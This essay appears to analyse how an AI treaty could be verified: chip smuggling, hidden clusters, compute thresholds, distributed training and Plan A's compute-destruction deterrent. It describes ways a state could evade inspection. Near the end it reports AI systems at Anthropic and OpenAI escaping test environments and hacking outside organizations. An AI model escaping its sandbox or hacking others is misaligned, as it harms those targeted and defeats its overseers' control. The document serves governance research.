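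Export controls can miss hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and nobody knows exactly how many. If an agreement took effect now, any count of chips based on sales records would therefore start with a large error. If the median estimate is right, the smuggled chips alone have enough computing power for more than six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

The smuggling of AI chips into China shows much less about hiding a working cluster than about hiding shipments. Smugglers have to deceive the seller and the American government while the chips are in transit. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so a Chinese buyer can install them in an ordinary data center that satellites can see. Reporters described scattered sales, often of a few hundred chips, with the largest single deals in the low thousands. None of this evidence points to a secret site that holds a large share of the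 smuggled chips, but a government that wanted to build one could start by buying from the same dealers.

The cases also show that large-scale smuggling tends to come to light, although often too late to stop it. In one case, a $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still counts its chips as smuggled. Epoch AI argues that finding a smuggler is easier than stopping a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals.

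### A diversion planned before the agreement

A state that expected an agreement might set chips aside before anyone began counting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered this possibility in its work on Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese controls on AI. It assumed that China competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carried out the plan's policies. It estimated with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

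The rest would be under joint control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that the two governments would find the biggest data centers easily and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The article puts the share they could track down at 98.5%. That leaves 1.5% hidden, slightly more than the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

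The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so that percentage range comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million chips. One of its storylines gives the covert project about 500,000, five times the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI Futures Project estimated how many chips a state could acquire and did not claim that they would all sit in one building or that the building would stay hidden. Its team thinks outsiders would very likely detect a project of that size eventually, but it is less sure of this than of the plan's later safeguards, which include much better lie detectors.

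Judging by chip smuggling, even the top of the AI Futures Project's range, 1.4%, may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's AI computing power, and China's buyers got them while the United States was trying to stop them. The comparison is not quite fair, since some of the smuggling led to indictments, and under an agreement the owners of many smuggled chips might declare them. American enforcement in Plan A is also much stronger than it has been so far. But the AI Futures Project's estimate depends heavily on the United States being competent, and the American record on chip exports is mixed. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

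### Other ways to look for undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as useful extras, because a determined state could get around them. They instead propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer would have to show that known data centers were following the rules and that nobody had a hidden one. Baker also wrote the 2023 review of nuclear inspections.

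Three of the layers are technical and address hidden clusters mostly by controlling chips. The parties could check a chip's chain of custody at every step from the factory to a declared data center. They could also require chips, or the servers that hold them, to stop working without regular approval, so that a hidden cluster would soon stop running. But current chips are probably not secure enough for this, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress.

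The other three layers rely on people, and states could start using them soon. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report violations, and financial rewards for reporting them. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues add that intelligence agencies could recruit sources and intercept messages without the other government's cooperation. Splitting training among many small sites would make satellites much less useful, but these methods would still work.

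Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. Union Carbide needed only 15 people for its first centrifuge cascade. The published lists probably leave out people who build and maintain the data centers, but they also include many people a secret project wouldn't need. The number of people who know a secret is also a poor guide to who will learn it, since Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's secrets even though its plants were hidden from the public.

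Harack and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme requires building special verification hardware and installing it in data centers, so it would work only at sites that inspectors know about. For hidden sites, methods that rely on people may become weaker over time, because a covert project will need fewer staff as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be needed to lead such projects and to build and maintain the data centers, but inspectors could have far fewer people to interview.

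## What could a hidden AI training run achieve?

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could exceed the strictest published treaty limit on AI training in about three days, but it would need about four and a half years to match the largest publicly known training run. How dangerous such a cluster would be depends on what counts as dangerous, how fast training methods improve, and whether the hidden developer has to start from scratch.

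### From chips to training runs

Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. In practice chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so 35% of an H100's full speed of 10^15 a second is a reasonable assumption. The total is

FLOP = chips × 10^15 × 0.35 × seconds

and for 10,000 chips running for a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, it comes to

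10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26.

The table gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need for runs of different totals.

| Training run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 11 months | 1 month | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 years | 11 months | 1 month | 3 days |
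| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known run | 450 years | 45 years | 4.5 years | 5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 900 years | 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |

The actual times could be half as long, because a developer that trains with less precise, 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations per second from each chip. But these estimates cover only one successful run, and experiments and failed attempts would add to them.

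### Where proposed treaties draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four include a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which an agreement would monitor or forbid training. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work toward AI much smarter than humans. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

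Scher and colleagues put the ban slightly below the computing used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They left this buffer because later methods would get more ability out of the same computing. They based the lower threshold on what had seemed harmless so far. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week at full speed, or three weeks at 35%. At the slower rate, the chips would need almost six years to reach 10^24.

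Another proposal forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP. The remaining two require licenses from 10^25 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^27. One of them also forbids clusters larger than about 10,000 H100s, and the other forbids clusters larger than about 100,000. A cluster at the lower cap would need nine years to exceed the 10^27 FLOP limit, and one at the higher cap would need eleven months.

How much a hidden site matters therefore depends on the limit an agreement sets. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips cannot exceed a limit of 10^27 in any useful time, but a cluster of 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out, can exceed a limit of 10^24 in a month.

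### How close is that to the leading models?

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data center, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 35% of full speed, it could do a 10^27 FLOP training run in under seven weeks.

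Most developers do not publish the size of their runs, so the true record may be higher. But recent figures from Anthropic suggest that many strong models need less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, quotes the company as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the main run, and that many used considerably less. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of the models it released in 2026, so its largest could have used more.

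If those figures are right, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do as much computing in a year as went into most of Anthropic's 2026 models. To build an equally good model, the hidden developer would also need the data and the methods, but it would have enough computing. This would have been much less clear a year earlier. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and it was natural to infer at the time that anyone who wanted to stay near the front would soon need far more.

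### An amount or a gap?

A bomb takes about 25 kg of uranium-235, however many bombs other countries have. AI might work the same way, with a certain amount of training compute yielding a model capable of catastrophic harm, whatever models other developers have. Or the danger might depend on how far the hidden developer is ahead of or behind the leading ones, in which case a secret project years behind would be much less worrying, however large it was.

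*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a case for an absolute level of capability. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm itself, if it could greatly speed up building one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on a few. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

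Defenders with better AI may still not be able to protect themselves in time. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies favor the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that even where defense eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. They conclude that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock does not become safe just because the rest of the world has bought many more.

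The AI Futures Project relies more on the gap in computing power. The covert project in its Plan A scenario has about 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, and the group expects it to advance slowly because computing power drives progress. Today's gap would be of a similar order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also estimated that December that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which would mean OpenAI was using roughly 1.6 to 2.4 million. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1% of that.

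One nuclear bomb can destroy a city no matter who else is armed, but it does not make its owner the equal of a state with thousands. A hidden model that could help someone make a pathogen would likewise be dangerous no matter what models others had. A hidden model meant to win a war or dominate an economy would have to be better than the other side's, so the size of its lead would matter more.

The two views also fit different treaties. Plan A lets the leading developers keep scaling up under supervision, so a covert project has to catch up with developers who are still advancing. Scher and colleagues' treaty stops the leaders, so a covert project that kept working would gain on them every year and eventually pass everyone who complied. A treaty that stops the leaders therefore needs a much lower limit on hidden computing than one that lets them continue.

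Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. The 25 kg figure for uranium is rounded, but physicists know how uranium behaves, whereas a compute threshold is a guess with a safety margin. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their proposed treaty would let people keep using them. With mid-2025 methods, a secret run just over the treaty's limit would produce a model weaker than many that are free to download. The run would violate the treaty, but it would become a threat only as methods improved.

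### The amount keeps falling

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the amount falls to a third every year. Barnett, in 2026, cites published estimates of threefold to sixtyfold reductions a year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

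The next table takes an ability that costs 10^27 FLOP today and gives the number of H100s that could train it within a year.

| When the run starts | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 91,000 | 91,000 |
| In one year | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| In two years | 10,000 | 25 |
| In three years | 3,400 | fewer than 1 |

The right-hand column is hard to believe as a forecast, since it ends with one chip doing the work of 91,000. Estimates at the top of the range probably describe a short burst or a particular kind of task. But even at the slow column's rate, in two years a 10^27 run would be within reach of a 10,000-chip cluster, and soon after that it would need a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably.

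This is also why the figure of nine years for 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 chips is unrealistic, because a developer would finish sooner by waiting for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, waiting t years shortens the run to 9 / 3^t years, and the total time, t + 9 / 3^t, is smallest when t is about two. The developer would spend two years waiting or experimenting and eleven months training, finishing in three years instead of nine. By the same reasoning, it could match Grok 4 in under two and a half years. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and it uses a similar trade-off to estimate how long a run can sensibly get.

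The three-year figure assumes that the hidden developer gets the better methods from somewhere. Past progress came from the whole field, which had far more chips and people than a covert project would have. If other developers publish their methods, the covert project can use them too. Plan A would make a good deal of this research public, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters would be big enough to use it. The forum user backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures undermine this reasoning, because unmonitored clusters may be nearly big enough already. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research itself. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs, and an unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research elsewhere.

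### Experiments in a single server

A covert project could also work on methods before attempting a large run, much as Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye before it built Natanz. That early work may not need much hardware.

Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into developing each one. Many took little, but among those that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. Barnett also examined what would have happened under a cap on computing, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically, even one as tight as eight H100s. Eight H100s fit in one server, which is too small for satellites to find or for any plausible treaty to count.

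However, small experiments can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that help little or even hurt in small models and help much only in large ones. In his made-up example, "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each input, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A secret laboratory with one server might try such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

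Davidson asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, and he thinks the effect on that question is small because large companies probably measure their progress at large scale every few months. A covert laboratory could not do so as easily, but that difficulty would matter less for one with 10,000 chips, which could run more than a hundred experiments of 10^24 FLOP a year, or eleven of 10^25. Such a cluster might be more useful to its owner for running many experiments than for one long training run.

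The supply of researchers may limit a secret laboratory more than chips do. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier methods, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. This limit would weaken if AI systems could do the research. A covert project that obtained a capable enough model could run many copies of it on a modest cluster to look for better methods, without a large training run.

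### Finishing a model that already exists

The hidden developer may not need to train a model from scratch. It could take a finished model and train it further, which the industry calls post-training. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on any additional training of models made before the agreement. Anyone can download many of those models, so inspectors could not stop people from using them. The limit is meant to stop people from changing them very much.

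A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^23 FLOP in eight hours. A hundred of them, which fit in a shipping container, would take a month. Even the 16 that the treaty leaves unmonitored would reach it in about seven months, or ten weeks at full speed. Of all the limits in the published proposals, this one is the easiest to break in secret. Another proposal avoids having to measure computation by requiring a license for any change that makes a model more capable, but inspectors would still have to find out that someone had made the change.

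Uranium enriched to 60% needs only about 1% of the total work to reach weapons grade. Similarly, training a 10^26 FLOP model for a further 10^23 FLOP adds only 0.1% to the computing used, but how much this improves the model is much less certain than the result of further enriching uranium. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that from about 2024 companies improved existing models through further training about as much as they could have through larger initial runs, with a tiny fraction of the computing, at least for a time. Companies have since used much more computing for this stage, which suggests that the gains available from small amounts run out. The makers of a secret project's starting model might already have achieved most of those gains.

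Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing it, so regular checks will show if 44 kg is gone from a declared store. This doesn't work for models, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Barnett adds that ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips, and that the developer would find it much easier than an outsider to slip one out. A government could therefore let inspectors supervise an entire permitted run and still have a copy of the resulting model in another building the next day.

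### Spreading a run over many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid detection by splitting a large run among many small clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to split a run. In one, a large company links several of its own data centers, which remain easy to find. In the other, many separate participants train a model together over the internet. The second interests treaty designers because each site could be small enough to escape notice.

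Models trained over the internet have so far been small. Jaime Sevilla's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that training the largest took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest conventional runs. The compute used in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and at those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years. Sevilla expects the trend to slow before then. He thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to assemble enough chips this decade.

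He compares them with earlier projects that pooled strangers' computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their machines to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, about as fast as 2,400 H100s at full speed. At that rate, a 100-day run could have reached 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Bitcoin network is much larger. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These are limits on what volunteers and investors might assemble in public. A government hiding a program would not need to attract participants, but it would need to get the chips, and it would have fewer than the public total.

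Scattered training also wastes computing. Sevilla roughly extrapolates from published experiments that a run spread over 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as the same run in one place. If so, 100,000 chips in small clusters would accomplish about as much as 17,000 in one place, which is still more than the 10,000 chips at which satellites become useful.

MIRI's own treaty left room for this. It required registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and forbade linking smaller ones to work together. But if inspectors found one site, a developer with thousands of chips spread across sites below the limit could deny that the site was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarizes a simulation of how well training would work on such a network. Because of the results, MIRI added a second limit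 to the treaty, which now also requires registration of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

According to MIRI, the memory limit would force an evader to use five times as many sites for a frontier-scale run and would nearly double the cost. Technicians would have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of sites, and any of them could report the operation. To detect the network, MIRI relies on these technicians, the search for existing chips at the start of the agreement, and surprise inspections, which might link one site to the others. A dispersed network gives off less heat in any one place, but it needs many more purchases, leases and people, and outsiders found Kahuta through traces of that kind.

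MIRI calls it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. The simulation supports only part of that judgment. It extrapolates from small published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried, so the fivefold figure could be well off, though a limit on memory would clearly increase the number of sites. The chance that a technician would talk is a guess, and it would be lower in a country where talking is dangerous. The new limit also applies to frontier-scale runs and does little to restrict experiments on a single server or further training that fits on 16 chips.

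## Would a covert AI developer have to go public to scale up?

Pakistan and Iran needed years to expand their pilot programs into large plants, and they did most of that work after the programs were publicly known. A state that trained AI in secret might never face that stage, because it could develop its methods on a small hidden cluster and do the large training run in data centers that were already publicly known.

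### Reasons to come forward

Civilian use is an even more plausible cover story for AI than for enrichment. Iran struggled to explain why it was making reactor fuel when its only power reactor was going to use Russian fuel. A government with a huge data center has little to explain, because businesses and the public already use AI. It would want to hide a data center only if an agreement banned what it planned to do there, and even then it could own most of its chips openly.

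A patron's protection matters less for a covert AI project than it did for nuclear weapons programs. Pakistan expanded its program with American tolerance, but the United States and China, the states best placed to hide a large AI project, need no protector. Astral Codex Ten remarks that no other country can really do much with AI. A smaller state would have to smuggle its chips or get them from a friendly country that probably knew what they were for.

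A covert developer might reveal its work to gain leverage, as North Korea did, but it could do so without giving away the site. North Korea had to take Hecker into the centrifuge hall to be believed, whereas an AI developer could let foreign experts try its model over a network. Bas and Coe's work on preventive war suggests the developer would wait until the model was finished, because an unfinished project invites attack. Once the model exists, copies of it can survive the destruction of the data center, so an attack achieves less and disclosure is less risky.

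The physical demands of expanding a nuclear program do have a close counterpart in AI. A cluster much above 10,000 H100-equivalents needs power and cooling equipment that satellites can detect, at least if nobody has disguised it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan wrote that, as they understood it, most AI chips fail after about five years, which would badly hurt a covert project that couldn't buy more. Iran could make its own replacement centrifuges, but no state could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. A hidden cluster might therefore shrink, though its owner could still make progress by improving its methods.

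A company would have more trouble than a government paying for a large AI project in secret. At $30,000 per chip, 500,000 H100s would cost $15 billion, not including buildings or electricity. A large state could afford that, but a company would have to raise the money from investors and earn it back from customers, and it can't sell a model that nobody knows about. Leading developers already spend more on running their models for users than on training them, so the income that pays for the next model depends on large, visible data centers. To run its model, a military project needs only enough chips to serve its own staff.

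So a company that wanted to keep growing would probably have to go public, and a government would not.

### Using the data centers that already exist

When outsiders exposed Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, Iran had just over 100 centrifuge casings, and it took about ten years to install 18,000 centrifuges. By contrast, a government that decided to break an AI agreement could start with data centers that were already full of chips.

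Take the one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 35% of full speed, the time it needs to reach the strictest proposed limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is

10^24 / (700,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 4,100 seconds,

or a little over an hour, against three days for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. Passing a limit isn't the same as having a dangerous model, and a 10^27 FLOP run would still take the Indiana site almost seven weeks. But in 2013 Iran needed two or three months to make material for a single bomb at its declared plants, and it had to rearrange its machines to do it. The data center needs new software.

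The AI Futures Project's Plan A would try to make conversion harder. In *AI 2040*, the project's scenario setting out the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the plan has two types of data center. Those that serve customers would stay private but have slow connections between their chips, which would make training on them extremely inefficient. At the others, where companies do research and train models, monitors from several countries would make sure all activity was logged and published.

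Judging by the models that people have trained over the internet, the slow connections would hinder a cheater but not stop it completely. The connections also have to stay slow. A government that controlled the building could try to rewire it to make them faster, and inspectors would have to notice.

### The "dry tinder" objection

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, says he thinks Plan A would make the stock of convertible data centers much more dangerous. The plan holds back software improvements from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, any government or company with enough chips could start a far faster "intelligence explosion" than if there had never been a deal, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI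 systems.

The size of the effect depends on how much faster research goes with ten times the computing power. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of about five times faster, while Kokotajlo guessed about three on Lawfare. If s is this speedup and computing power has grown tenfold n times, research goes s^n times faster. The table applies this to progress that would have taken a year at the start of the deal.

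| Deal collapses in | Growth in computing power | Time needed if s = 5 | Time needed if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The bottom row is hard to take literally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that extra chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to show results. Even so, a few weeks would leave other governments very little time to respond.

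Davidson adds that software advances would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies have to publish new training methods, and a group of governments decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheater could apply all the forbidden methods at once.

Plan A's answer is what its authors call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending encrypted messages. Davidson has three doubts about this:

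- **Detection.** Finding a violation might take days, which could be too long. The cheater could copy its models to another location before anyone destroyed the data centers.
- **Speed of destruction.** The cheater could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and fly in troops to defend the site.
- **Willingness.** This is the doubt that worries him most. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here the same fear would stop it from enforcing the deal.

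China would also be weaker after the exchange. Under the plan, each country keeps a reserve of chips that the other can't threaten, about as large as its whole stock before the deal. Davidson calculates that mutual destruction would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. He doubts that any president would choose to wreck most of the economy. One fix he suggests is letting AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which few governments would accept.

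*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists this objection among the constructive ones. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that compute destruction is a fail-safe, and that the plan could go ahead without it at greater risk. If the deal broke down, the data centers built under it would be destroyed, leaving each country with what it had at the start. He also thought the data centers might be destroyed without any special arrangement, because governments that feared a race to superintelligence might fire missiles at each other's.

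That would deal with the extra chips, but it assumes that governments would act, which is what Davidson doubts most. Governments do sometimes destroy a rival's program, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but Israel didn't have to sacrifice its own reactor to do it.

Davidson leans toward the reverse plan, in which governments stop growth in chips and let software improve slowly. No stockpile would build up, and governments could always add chips later. But better software is likely to leak to covert projects. He would reduce leaks by strengthening security, favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on hardware a covert project is likely to have. In a reply on Forethought's site, a reader objected that software progress is less predictable than growth in chips and harder to govern.

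The two plans guard against different kinds of cheating. Plan A relies on chips because a hidden laboratory can copy a published method but not a chip. The drawback is a huge declared stock of chips that a government could seize. Davidson's version keeps the declared stock small but gives a hidden laboratory more to copy.

### Would a hidden project fall behind?

In the branch of Plan A in which China cheats, China's secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement took the branch to mean that the project reaches superintelligence around 2044. The commenter noted that the pause begins only about a year before the leading companies would have reached superintelligence, and asked why the project needs more than ten years to do one year of work.

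One of the plan's authors replied that the project has too little computing power to go faster. We can roughly check this with Kokotajlo's rule of thumb. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research. That is 200 times what the project has, so the project should be about 12 times slower, or about 40 times slower with the figure Davidson uses. That fits a delay of more than a decade. But if the right comparison is a single leading company with a tenth of the world's research chips, the project is only four to eight times slower. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the leading companies learn from one another, and on a rule that Kokotajlo offered as a guess.

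Commenters raised other difficulties:

- The covert project could copy the methods that companies publish. The authors' answer is to hold back progress in methods and to steer companies toward advances that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training exercises and software built for particular hardware.
- The covert project might discover a new, brain-like design that needs far less computing. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply held that sudden improvements of this kind, at far less than the leading companies' computing power, have been rare.
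- A covert project could combine its discoveries with declared capacity. If it secretly built a better model, one commenter suggested, it could use the model to plan how to get a few percent of the declared chips out of range of attack and then run the model on those.

The last objection is the hardest to answer with an estimate of the project's speed, because the project needs many chips only at the end.

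The authors also think covert projects become much more worrying if a deal starts after AI has taken over a large share of AI research, because a hidden cluster could then do much of its own research. In their scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can automate coding. Kokotajlo said in August 2026 that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they had not fully automated research.

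### What happens if someone finds it?

A discovered AI project might face sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, argued in 2025 that states may threaten to sabotage rival projects that get too close to dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes compute destruction as a version of MAIM.

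Others would use sabotage to win. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) proposes an American program that would also try to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. Kokotajlo said a policy of slowing China against its will could range from strict export controls through cyberattacks to military strikes. His group does not recommend such a policy.

Such threats discourage hiding if they apply only to undeclared projects, because declaring is then the safer choice. If a government instead threatens every project that gets too advanced, a declared data center is the easiest target, and a rival has more reason to hide, as Iraq did after losing its reactor. Under MAIM, at least in outline, governments would threaten projects for what they could achieve, so it may push some of them into hiding.

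The threat also has to be believable. Suppose that a secret project is worth G to its owner if it succeeds and costs L if others find and destroy it, and that q is the chance of discovery. Then hiding pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × L.

One commenter on Plan A considered a world where the great powers had dismantled their own chip factories. The commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project there at over 70%, and expected the great powers to bomb it. At 70%, hiding a project is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 2.3 times the loss from failure. Those odds would strongly deter most weapons programs, but they might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to determine who ran the world.

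### Hiding the model instead of the building

Satellites and chip counts can reveal a data center, but not what the models inside it can do. A developer with a well-known site can train a stronger model than it releases and use it internally. Some developers already limit their best models to their own staff, the government and chosen partners. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked Plan A partly because it would spread access more widely.

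The nuclear case closest to this is South Africa, which made the uranium for its secret bombs at a publicly known plant.

Events in July 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn about a known developer, even one that hasn't hidden its data centers. According to Kokotajlo's interviewer on Lawfare, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. In early August, people were still waiting for independent reports on the OpenAI case, and Kokotajlo complained that the company was releasing the details a few at a time.

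Publishing everything that happens at training sites, as Plan A proposes, would address this more directly than any search for secret buildings. It would also be a much larger concession than nuclear inspection, which a state can accept without giving away its centrifuge designs. A company that published its training runs would give its methods to competitors. Plan A supports this because it would help other companies catch up and prevent a monopoly, but it also gives developers a strong reason to keep their best work out of the monitored sites.
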